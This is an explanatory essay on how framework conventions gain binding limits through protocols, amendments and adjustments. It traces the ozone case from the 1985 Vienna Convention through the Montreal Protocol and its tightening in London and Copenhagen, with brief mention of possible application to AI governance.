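# Framework conventions and their protocols: when weak treaties become binding, and what that implies for frontier AI

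## What a framework convention contains and how a protocol adds binding limits

A framework convention is a treaty that states an aim, places general duties on the states that join it and creates a standing forum, but leaves binding limits to later agreements. These are usually protocols, which are separate treaties under the convention that bind only the states that ratify them. Governments have used this method mostly for the environment, starting in the 1970s with the Mediterranean and air pollution in Europe, and later for the ozone layer and the climate. They have also used it for conventional weapons and tobacco, and some scholars now discuss it for artificial intelligence. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares a framework convention for AI with the more familiar practice of writing a separate treaty for each problem.

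Framework conventions are attractive because states that cannot agree on limits today can at least agree to keep meeting about them. Whether those meetings lead to limits varies sharply from one treaty to the next.

### How a treaty binds a state

The name of a treaty has almost no legal effect. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* follows the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A protocol is therefore a full treaty, and a state that has joined the parent convention is not bound by the protocol until it consents to it separately.

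A state consents to a treaty in stages. Negotiators first adopt a text, which settles the wording but binds nobody. A government may then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not make the state a party, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. To ratify, the state formally declares its consent and deposits the declaration with an agreed keeper of the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same effect as ratifying.

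Even then the treaty may not yet be law, because entry into force usually requires a set number of ratifications. The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* needed twenty. A protocol under it needs eleven, unless the protocol itself sets another figure.

A treaty may be legally binding and still require very little of its parties. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, a treaty among European and North American states, commits its parties to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". Its 1985 Sulphur Protocol, which is equally binding, required each party to cut its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Under the convention, a government whose emissions rose could claim that it had tried and that more was not possible, and other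 states would struggle to prove otherwise. Under the protocol, they could compare its 1980 and 1993 figures. A dated percentage like this is a specific binding obligation, meaning a duty precise enough for others to identify a breach.

Not every protocol is this precise. In 1996 the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) reviewed existing treaties for governments about to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol. *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996), the resulting paper, describes protocols that mix firm and soft provisions. For example, a 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds has one mandatory annex and three advisory ones.

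### The usual parts

*Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) finds no legal definition of a framework convention and no fixed model, only features that such treaties tend to share. The convention sets out objectives, some broad commitments and a general system of governance. Detailed rules and specific targets go into other agreements, which states may conclude later or at the same time. The Mediterranean states concluded protocols at the same time as their 1976 convention, and a state could not ratify the convention without also taking on substantive protocol duties (Gehring, 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*). A looser definition, quoted in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022), allows the details to be left to national legislation instead of a protocol.

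The ozone convention has all the standard parts. Its aim is to protect health and the environment from human damage to the ozone layer. The central duty, in Article 2, is to take "appropriate measures", but parties must take the steps listed there only as far as their means and capabilities allow. They must adopt policies to control an activity "should it be found" that it does harm, but the article does not specify who makes the finding. An annex lists substances that scientists thought could alter the ozone layer, including the industrial gases CFC-11 and CFC-12 as well as methane, carbon dioxide and water, but sets no limit on any of them. The firmer duties concern information. Parties must cooperate in research and report the measures they take.

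The rest of the convention sets up institutions and procedures. A Conference of the Parties (COP), in which each party has one vote, meets regularly to review the science and the parties' performance, and it can set up expert bodies. A secretariat prepares the meetings and compiles the reports. Three articles let the COP make new law by adopting protocols, amendments and annexes. A state cannot join a protocol without joining the convention, and a state that leaves the convention also leaves all its protocols. Only the parties to a protocol can make decisions about it. Enforcement is weak, because a dispute goes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if the states concerned have accepted that in advance. Otherwise it goes to a conciliation commission, whose award is only a recommendation.

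New protocols can use much of this apparatus. According to the UNFCCC secretariat, they typically use the parent convention's secretariat, but arrangements for meetings vary. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has its own meeting of parties, while the air pollution protocols share a single governing body. Every party to the convention sits on that body, but only the parties to a protocol decide on amendments to it.

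A framework convention gives its protocols a meeting place, a staff and an agenda, but states must still consent to each protocol by agreeing on a text and then ratifying it. Matz-Lück points out that framework conventions and protocols remain subject to the ordinary law of treaties, so they are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. The difficulty of adding a protocol depends partly on how many states must agree to it. Roberts, in *UNCITRAL and ISDS Reforms*, a set of slides on reforming investment arbitration, treats that number as a design choice ranging from unanimity to a bare minimum of states.

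### Routes to a stricter duty

Deepening a treaty system means making its duties more specific, stricter or better enforced. A protocol is only one way to do this, and the main ways differ in who has to agree. The thresholds below for amendments and annexes come from the Vienna Convention; thresholds in other treaties vary.

| Route | Who adopts it | By what vote | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
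| Protocol | The COP, or a separate diplomatic conference | Usually consensus; many treaties allow a two-thirds or three-quarters vote | Only states that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| Amendment | The parties to the convention or protocol in question | Consensus if possible; failing that, three-quarters for the convention or two-thirds for a protocol | Only parties that ratify it, once enough have done so |
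| New or revised annex | The same parties | The same vote as an amendment | Every party that does not object within six months |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol only) | The protocol's parties | Consensus if possible; failing that, two-thirds, including majorities of both developed and developing countries | Every party, even one that voted against |
| COP decision | The COP, or a protocol's meeting of parties | Nearly always consensus | Legally disputed; parties often treat it as binding |

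Consensus here means that nobody formally objects. It requires less than unanimity, because a state with no strong view can stay silent and let a text pass, but any determined state can still veto it.

An amendment binds only the parties that ratify it, so the old and new versions of a treaty can be in force at the same time, and two parties to the same protocol can have different obligations. Changes to annexes mostly avoid this problem because silence counts as acceptance, and a government has to act to stay out. Treaties differ in how they treat an objection. Under the 1946 whaling convention, three-quarters of the members can change the catch rules, and if one state opts out, the others get extra time to do the same, so that none is bound while a competitor is not. Under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention, a single objection stops the change for everyone.

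The Vienna Convention confines annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. In older treaties, technical annexes also held substantive rules, such as the list of species that nobody may trade or of wastes that nobody may dump at sea. Gehring suggests that the importance of these annexes made states wary of a quick procedure for changing them. Later treaties reserved the quick procedure for details and moved the substance into protocols, which need ratification. Gehring found no other treaty that copied the Montreal adjustment procedure, which can bind a state against its vote. States seem to accept easy procedures mainly where little is at stake, or where they already know what the procedure will be used for.

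COP decisions are the fastest route, but their legal force is the least certain. The Sulphur Protocol set a target for 1993 but none for later years, so the governing body of the air pollution convention "noted a common understanding among the Parties" that emissions should not rise again. This required no ratification. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste went further and decided by consensus to ban exports of such waste from the rich industrial countries of the OECD to all others. Some parties objected that a COP could not change their substantive obligations, so in 1995 the COP adopted the ban again as an amendment. Eleven years later, the amendment had still not entered into force.

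Wiersema (2013), in *The New International Law-Makers?*, argues that such a decision should be judged by how it relates to the parties' existing treaty obligations. By that test, the sulphur decision seems well founded because it filled a gap in a duty that states had accepted, while the Basel ban seems more open to challenge because it replaced a permit system with a prohibition. Gehring gives less weight to formal status, arguing that a government that ignores a consensus it joined damages its reputation and may also unravel a bargain from which it gains. This argument is persuasive for decisions that belong to a package deal, but less so where a state gets nothing from the package.

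### The case for two steps, and the case against

Much of the argument for adding limits by protocol is that it gives states time. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describe protocols as additions that states make when the science improves or political agreement develops. (Both worked on the tobacco treaty at the World Health Organization, so they were advocates as well as analysts.) Air pollution is again the best example. In the 1970s fish were dying in acidified Nordic lakes, and no one could trace the acid to a particular source. Gehring's earlier article, *International Environmental Regimes*, points out that while the link to emissions in Britain, Germany or Poland remained unproven, those countries could deny that cutting emissions would help. A joint monitoring programme then combined national emission figures with weather models and published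 yearly tables of how much sulphur passed from each country to every other. Governments stopped seriously contesting the method. In Gehring's account, everyone's acceptance of the same appraisal mattered more than the degree of scientific certainty.

A standing forum also keeps governments discussing the subject. Treaties without one, such as the 1940 convention on nature protection in the Western Hemisphere, became known as "sleeping treaties". Where a COP exists, reluctant governments have to face the question again at each meeting, with newer evidence and with other states and their own citizens watching. They can also address it in parts. *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) bases this approach on the premise that smaller, more manageable obligations advance the overall goal. States can also agree an early, general treaty while political support lasts, which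 is why the Independent Panel's *International Health Law in Perspective* (2021), a background paper on pandemic reform, favoured the method during COVID-19.

The obvious drawback of using two steps is delay, because each treaty must be negotiated and ratified while the damage continues. A deeper objection is that a vague convention may reflect a deadlock, and the states that blocked limits the first time also sit in the forum that is supposed to produce them. Gehring, who is broadly sympathetic to the method, reports that the air pollution, ozone and climate conventions all lacked hard limits because the negotiating states could not agree on any. In the footnotes, Gehring cites Lawrence Susskind, who called the approach "fundamentally flawed" in the 1994 book *Environmental Diplomacy*, and adds that Susskind blames it for problems common to treaties in general.

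The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the weak treaty. If no state was ready for limits, the alternative was no treaty, and little was lost by starting with a weak one. But if a smaller group was ready, years spent on a text that everyone could sign may have held that group back. Even when a convention does acquire strict protocols, we cannot tell from the legal texts whether the forum helped produce them or states' interests changed for other reasons.

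### Ten states and a solvent

Ten invented states, A to J, each produce 100 tonnes a year of a harmful solvent. All ten join a framework convention on the Vienna model, which requires them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate in research and report to the COP. The COP then adopts a protocol that requires every party to halve its production within five years. The protocol enters into force after five ratifications. States A to F ratify it, G signs but does not ratify, and H, I and J do not sign.

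Five years after entry into force, A to F may each produce no more than 50 tonnes. If A still produces 80, it is in breach, and anyone with its production figures can show this. G, which has only signed the protocol, does not have to cut production but must in good faith avoid defeating the protocol's purpose. H, I and J have no obligations under the protocol, though they still report and vote as parties to the convention. Suppose A to F all comply, and H, I and J each double their output to supply the customers those six no longer can. Total production returns to 1,000 tonnes, and the only possible complaint against H, I and J is that the measures they took under the convention were not "appropriate".

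Now A to F decide to tighten the limit to 25 tonnes. An amendment needs four of their six votes to be adopted and four ratifications to enter into force. If only A, B, C and D ratify, the new limit binds those four, and E and F remain under the old one. If the protocol had an adjustment clause like Montreal's, the new limit could bind E and F even if they voted against it. Neither route binds H, I and J, which will have to make cuts only if they ratify the protocol.

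## From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol: how the first binding limits were agreed

In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, but it did not limit any chemicals. On 16 September 1987, many of the same governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which obliged developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases by the end of the 1990s. Advocates of framework conventions rely heavily on this sequence, so it matters how much the convention contributed to the protocol.

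The gases were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used to propel sprays, cool refrigerators, clean electronics and blow foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began coordinating research in 1977, and in 1981 the governments on its Governing Council decided to start work on a convention.

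### The attempt to put controls into the Vienna package

Some negotiators wanted limits from the start. Finland, Norway and Sweden submitted the first draft convention in January 1982 and later proposed an annex to control CFCs. By January 1985 the talks had produced a draft protocol with two rival versions of its central article. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) includes both.

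One version came from the Toronto Group (Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States). Each country could choose one of four options. Three would have cut CFC use in aerosols by at least 70 per cent, and the fourth would have cut total CFC use by 20 per cent. The other version came from the European Community, the forerunner of the EU. It would have cut CFC use in aerosols by 30 per cent and capped each country's capacity to produce CFCs.

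Each side proposed roughly the controls it had already adopted. The United States, Canada and Sweden had restricted CFC sprays in the late 1970s, while the European Community had frozen its CFC production capacity and trimmed its aerosol use. Either plan would therefore have cost its sponsors little but the other side a good deal.

Each side was also right about the faults in the other's plan. Community plants were running at about 65 per cent of capacity, so output could grow by half before a cap had any effect, and the American expert warned that irreparable damage might come first. The European Commission, which called the Toronto plan a "multi-option to disaster", replied in its *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) that spray cans were the wrong target. Between 1976 and 1983 the main producers' annual sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 432,000 to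 212,000 tonnes, but sales for other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000. If those other uses grew by only 3 per cent a year, production would triple before 2030 almost regardless of what happened to sprays.

In early 1985, the scientific evidence was not strong enough to settle the argument. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, favoured strong action but told the working group that the historical data did not yet show that human activity had significantly reduced total ozone. An observer from the European chemical manufacturers' federation presented model results in which the threat stayed distant even if CFC use grew substantially. The group sent both versions to Vienna, and the conference adopted the convention without choosing between them.

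The conference did pass a resolution on next steps, recorded in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985). The resolution asked Tolba to reconvene a working group on the protocol, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987". It also urged states to control their own CFC emissions in the meantime. The resolution was not part of the treaty and bound no one, but Japan still objected. UNEP's *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act* (1985) records Japan's view that any decision on whether to continue work on a protocol should wait for more scientific results.

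### The ozone hole and the models

Two months after the Vienna conference, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*). By 1984 the ozone layer above their Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, the British research funder. Models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade, and Farman and colleagues presented their measurements as evidence that such models were inadequate. Satellite data then showed that the loss extended across the Antarctic, as *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985* (Jones and Shanklin, 1995)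 recounts.

The meeting records suggest that the ozone hole had at least some influence on the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's deputy director raised it when he opened the talks in December 1986, and Argentina, the country nearest to it, brought it up at that session and again in February 1987. The hole gave delegates a reason to worry, but they could not use it to set a specific limit because the models behind the proposed limits could not reproduce it. Popular histories often treat the hole as the cause of the Protocol, but Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation and later wrote *Ozone Diplomacy*, rejected that view because scientists could not yet explain the hole, so it gave negotiators no clear guidance.

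A large assessment by the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other agencies had pulled the research together by early 1986, but at the February 1987 session European and American delegates still predicted quite different rates of ozone decline. Tolba feared that governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. In April UNEP brought the leading modellers to Würzburg in West Germany, where they ran nine control scenarios through their separate models and got very similar results. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the session later that month records two main conclusions: that a true global freeze on emissions of all the fully halogenated CFCs would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent until 2050, and that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would probably not be enough.

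The models could agree and still be wrong, and all of them failed to account for the ozone loss over Antarctica. Their agreement did remove an argument for delay, much as the shared monitoring programme had in the European air pollution talks.

In 1987, governments knew that CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, that chlorine was accumulating there, and that models predicted damage. They also knew of the severe ozone loss over Antarctica, but not that CFCs were responsible for it. West Germany, by then one of the governments pressing for deep cuts, conceded in April that science had not yet established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to human health. It argued that proof would probably come too late to be of use. The protocol's preamble describes its limits as "precautionary measures".

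Stronger evidence came just after the signing. In August and September 1987, scientists using research aircraft flown from southern Chile found high levels of a reactive chlorine compound in the same air that was losing ozone. They announced their first results about two weeks after the Montreal conference. In March 1988, a panel convened by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere.

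### American law and the producers

American law also set a standard short of proof. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to endanger health by affecting the stratosphere. The EPA banned most CFC sprays in 1978 but then stalled on other uses. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to make it act. The settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether the country needed further controls. The American delegation therefore negotiated under a legal deadline, and the EPA's decision could well have imposed strict rules on American companies but not on their foreign competitors.

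The companies saw the same risk. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. DuPont, the world's largest producer, endorsed international limits the same month. At a negotiating session in February 1987, the American delegate said the US chemical industry was willing to develop substitutes and support controls, and contrasted this with the industry representatives sitting on some other countries' delegations, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). European producers resisted limits for longer. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book, describes the European Community as following its industry's position and reflecting the views of Britain, France and Italy.

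DuPont's position had changed only partly by the time the protocol was signed. In 1986 the American industry accepted a limit on growth, which was far less than a 50 per cent cut. In early March 1988, after the signing, DuPont was still telling US senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. Its announcement that it would stop making CFCs, the most famous part of the story, came later that month, after the NASA panel reported. That was too late to explain the treaty.

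### From a freeze to a 50 per cent cut

When talks resumed in Geneva in December 1986, the parties to the earlier dispute had new positions. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records three main proposals. The United States wanted a freeze at or near current levels, followed by scheduled cuts that might reach 95 per cent. Canada wanted a global ceiling on emissions, divided among countries by a formula weighted 75 per cent on national income and 25 per cent on population. The Community suggested limiting production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, and leaving any further limits to a review.

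The Community then made concessions at each session. In February it supported an early freeze and accepted that some reduction might be a sensible precaution. In April it offered an automatic 20 per cent cut after the freeze, which it called the strictest limit that the largest possible number of countries would accept. Switzerland went further, proposing 50 per cent within five years, and Tolba wanted production at zero by 2000. The draft that UNEP circulated for the Montreal conference included the 50 per cent cut, and the only open question about the cut's timing was whether to specify "eight" or "ten" years.

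Delegates also disagreed about what to measure. The Community wanted to control production because there were few producers to watch, and its delegate argued that CFCs could not be emitted if nobody produced them. Countries that imported CFCs objected that a production freeze would give existing producers a permanent monopoly. The United States preferred "adjusted production", meaning production plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs destroyed. The Community thought this too complicated. In February one expert suggested a simpler version called "consumption", and the final text limits both consumption and production.

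### The limits of 1987

The protocol covers five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers. The main limits, as they stand in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), were these:

| Substances | Start of limit | Maximum yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115 | July 1989 | 100% of the 1986 level |
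| The same five CFCs | July 1993 | 80% of the 1986 level |
| The same five CFCs | July 1998 | 50% of the 1986 level |
| Halon-1211, 1301 and 2402 | January 1992 | 100% of the 1986 level |

The same percentages applied to production, except that producers could exceed them by 10 per cent of their 1986 output, or 15 per cent in the last stage. They could use this margin only to supply developing countries or to shift production between parties for efficiency. The protocol gave most developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with states that stayed out. It also let a country count plants already under construction if its legislation had provided for them before 1987. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants.

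The 50 per cent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. Governments opposed to the cut would therefore need a large majority to stop it, whereas in most treaties the supporters of a stricter limit need the votes.

The protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Eleven small consumers therefore could not bring it into force by themselves, and a large consumer could ratify early knowing that the cuts would not bind it until most of the world market was covered. Britain and several other Community members deposited their ratifications on 16 December 1988, about two weeks before the deadline.

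### How to calculate consumption

A party's consumption for a group of substances is the sum, over every substance *i* in the group, of:

$$C = \sum_i w_i \,(P_i + M_i - X_i)$$

Here *P* is production (less any amount destroyed), *M* is imports and *X* is exports, all in tonnes per year. The weight *w* is the substance's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer divided by the damage a tonne of CFC-11 does. In the 1987 schedule, CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 have a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 has 0.8 and CFC-115 has 0.6. Halons do much more damage per tonne, so halon-1211 has a weight of 3.0 and halon-1301 has 10.0.

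Take an invented developed country with these figures for 1986:

| Substance | Production | Imports | Exports | Net tonnes | Weight | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 40,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 30,000 |
| CFC-12 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 1.0 | 40,000 |
| CFC-113 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 0.8 | 24,000 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **94,000** |

The country's consumption limit is 94,000 weighted tonnes a year from July 1989, 75,200 from July 1993 and 47,000 from July 1998. It can choose which CFCs to cut. To reach the last figure, it could stop using CFC-11 and use 17,000 fewer tonnes of CFC-12, or stop using CFC-113 and use 23,000 fewer tonnes of CFC-12. Each government could therefore start with the uses that were cheapest to replace, but it could not offset CFCs against halons, because the two groups had separate limits.

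The country's weighted production, which has its own limit, was 98,000 tonnes in 1986. If it produces the same amount in 1990 but sells at home the 25,000 tonnes it used to export, its production is still within the freeze, but its consumption rises to 119,000 tonnes and puts it in breach. A limit on production alone would miss this increase, while a limit on consumption alone would let a country expand its factories as long as it sold the extra output abroad.

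### Rival explanations for the agreement

In Benedick's account, a growing scientific consensus, Tolba's pressure and American leadership led reluctant governments to agree before anyone had proof of harm. The political scientist Peter Haas made a related argument in 1992. He argued that what he called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and its causes, shaped the American position and, through it, the treaty. Its members worked in or advised the EPA, NASA and UNEP.

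The Würzburg meeting fits this account well. But American and European governments had access to much the same research, and for two years each drew conclusions that matched what its own industry could accept. The research showed that doing nothing was dangerous, but it did not establish that the cut should be 50 per cent. Governments settled that figure by bargaining. If the modellers thought that a true global freeze would keep ozone loss below 2 per cent until 2050, a government could have cited them in favour of stopping at the freeze.

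Commercial interest explains some of what the scientific account leaves out. Once American producers expected regulation at home, they had reason to want the same rules for everyone, and companies with the laboratories to develop substitutes could hope to sell them at a higher price. This helps explain why American industry stopped opposing a treaty in 1986, but not why the treaty was much stricter than the one industry had endorsed, or why the Community agreed to it while its own producers were still resisting. Industry's shift seems to have made the treaty easier to agree without being the main reason for it.

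A third explanation is that the treaty served American interests. The EPA estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs, and an international agreement was better for the country than domestic controls that foreign competitors could ignore. This explains Washington's ambition better than the other explanations do. But not everyone in the Reagan administration saw the national interest this way, and in the spring of 1987 some officials, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, tried to weaken the American position. American self-interest also doesn't explain by itself why Europe and Japan agreed, although the prospect of losing access to the American market probably helped persuade them.

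These explanations are largely compatible because each covers a different step. Research made the risk credible. An American statute with a low standard of proof, enforced by a lawsuit, then made a domestic rule likely. That prospect changed what American companies wanted and what their government demanded abroad. The statute seems the most necessary of these steps. If it had required proof of harm, the EPA could have waited until 1988, and DuPont would have had less reason to act in 1986.

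### What the convention contributed

The Vienna Convention was not yet in force when governments negotiated the protocol, and its Conference of the Parties had never met. In December 1986 the convention had only seven of the twenty ratifications it needed. It entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after the Montreal conference ended, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Tolba convened the conference under a decision of UNEP's Governing Council, according to the opening paragraph of UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987).

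The Vienna Convention could have delayed the Montreal Protocol, because the protocol could not enter into force before the convention did. At Montreal, the European Community promised that all its members would ratify the convention as soon as possible so that the protocol could start on time.

The stronger case for the two-step method rests on the Vienna resolution and the work that followed it. The resolution called for a workshop, which was held in two parts in 1986, and the workshop's comparison of control strategies went to the negotiators as a background document. The timetable also affected planning in Brussels, where the European Commission undertook in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985) to finish a full review of its CFC policy in the second half of 1986, in time for the closing stages of the protocol talks. In April 1987 West Germany cited its obligations under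 the convention as a reason to act, although the convention was not yet in force.

Scott, Reynolds and Lott argue in *Success and Failure Components of Global Environmental Cooperation* that modest laws fitted to political conditions can become building blocks for stricter ones. Vienna is a fair example if the building blocks include the draft protocol, the working group and the date. All of these could have existed without the convention, since the draft was older and UNEP could have set a timetable by itself. But if the March 1985 conference had ended without a treaty, it would have looked like a failure, and governments that wanted to wait, such as Japan's, would have found it easier to let the subject drop.

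However, the governments that pressed for cuts in 1987 had also pressed for the 1985 resolution, so the treaty may have followed the timetable only because they kept pushing. The American court settlement would still have forced a decision in 1987, and *Nature* would have published the discovery of the ozone hole whatever diplomats had done in Vienna. Even without the convention, governments would probably have agreed to some limits on CFCs within a few years. The Vienna process most likely brought the agreement sooner and made it worldwide, because a text, a chairman's working group and a conference date were already in place when American policy and the science changed.

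## How the ozone limits were tightened and nearly every state was brought in

By the end of 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol had replaced its 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a requirement that developed countries end almost all use of them by 1996. They had also extended the protocol to dozens of other chemicals. China and India, which had stayed out in 1987, had joined by then.

A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would have slowed their build-up in the air without stopping it, because they break down so slowly. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher, 1992) gives the common CFCs lifetimes of 75 to 110 years, which means that little more than 1 per cent of the gas in the air disappears each year, and factories and spray cans were adding far more than that. Ozone loss over Antarctica also grew worse. Between August and early October 1987 the ozone there thinned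 by more than half, and at an altitude of about 16.5 kilometres over 97 per cent of it vanished.

Governments moved quickly after the NASA panel reported in March 1988. The European Community, which had resisted deep cuts in 1987, decided in March 1989 to phase out CFCs by the end of the century. Two months later, around the parties' first meeting in Helsinki, some eighty governments endorsed the same goal in a non-binding declaration. When the parties met again in London in June 1990, their disagreements were mostly about how fast to phase out CFCs and who would pay.

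### CFC-11 under successive schedules

The protocol already covered CFCs, so the parties could change the dates by adjustment. An adjustment binds every party and can pass by vote if consensus fails. The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting, according to the treaty text reproduced by Japan's economy ministry, METI. An adjustment takes effect six months after the official notice unless the parties choose another date, under a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

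The parties used this procedure twice in under three years for CFC-11. The percentages are limits on a developed country's yearly consumption of CFCs, relative to its 1986 level.

| Agreed at | Cuts | End of use |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% from 1994 | 1996 |

Under the original schedule, a country that used 100 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986 and no other CFC could have used 355 tonnes in total from 1995 to 1999. The London schedule cut that total to 145 tonnes and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to 25, apart from small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

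The parties adopted the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and the adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no state has yet been bound after losing a vote. The voting rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out alone. The 1987 rule required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users a veto. At London the parties replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries,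 so developing countries could together block an adjustment however little they consumed.

### Adding new chemicals

The parties can add a substance to the protocol only by amendment, not by adjustment, and at London they adopted an amendment alongside the adjustments. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) lists ten more CFCs and the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Developed countries were to stop using the CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005.

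The amendment was due to enter into force on 1 January 1992 if twenty parties had ratified it by then, but too few had. It entered into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments from the same meeting, and only for the states that had ratified it. According to the WTO, the first four amendments, which date from 1990 to 1999, did not achieve universal ratification until 2014.

The two procedures work best in sequence, as the treatment of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) shows. These gases replaced CFCs in many uses and do much less damage to ozone, though still some. At London the parties only required reports on them. The Copenhagen Amendment capped each developed country's use at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, and set dates for phasing the gases out. Three years later the parties needed only an adjustment to tighten the cap. *Adjustments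 agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight". In 2007 another adjustment moved the phase-out date for developing countries from 2040 to 2030.

A state that ratifies an amendment therefore accepts both the limits written in it and that the other parties may later tighten them without asking it to ratify again. A state that does not ratify the amendment is bound by neither the original limits nor the tighter ones, so even the adjustment procedure depends on earlier consent.

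### Trade limits for states outside

Strict limits on members would have achieved little if production had moved to countries outside the protocol. Only 24 states and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and much of the developing world did not.

Under Article 4, parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-party without CFC factories would no longer be able to buy from parties, and one with factories would no longer be able to sell to them. The article also provided for a ban on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible.

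A non-party could avoid these bans if it met the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it. A state that had joined the protocol could still face them, because the London Amendment defined a non-party separately for each substance. A state that rejected the limits on carbon tetrachloride, for example, would count as a non-party for trade in that chemical. This gave states a commercial reason to ratify each amendment as well as the protocol.

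The trade rules were probably a major reason that South Korea, which exported cars, refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992. They could not have had the same effect on China or India, because both made their own CFCs and had enormous home markets.

### What China and India asked for

The ten-year delay applied to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person, and their use could grow up to that ceiling in the meantime. This was a modest concession for a small country, but China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990, so the ceiling would have allowed them some 600,000 weighted tonnes a year. That was nearly as much as all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the main producers sold in 1983. Both countries used only a small fraction of their allowance, but they planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes.

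Their governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy. They wanted a dedicated fund and access to the substitutes, many of which Western companies had patented. India also wanted its obligations to depend on receiving the money and technology.

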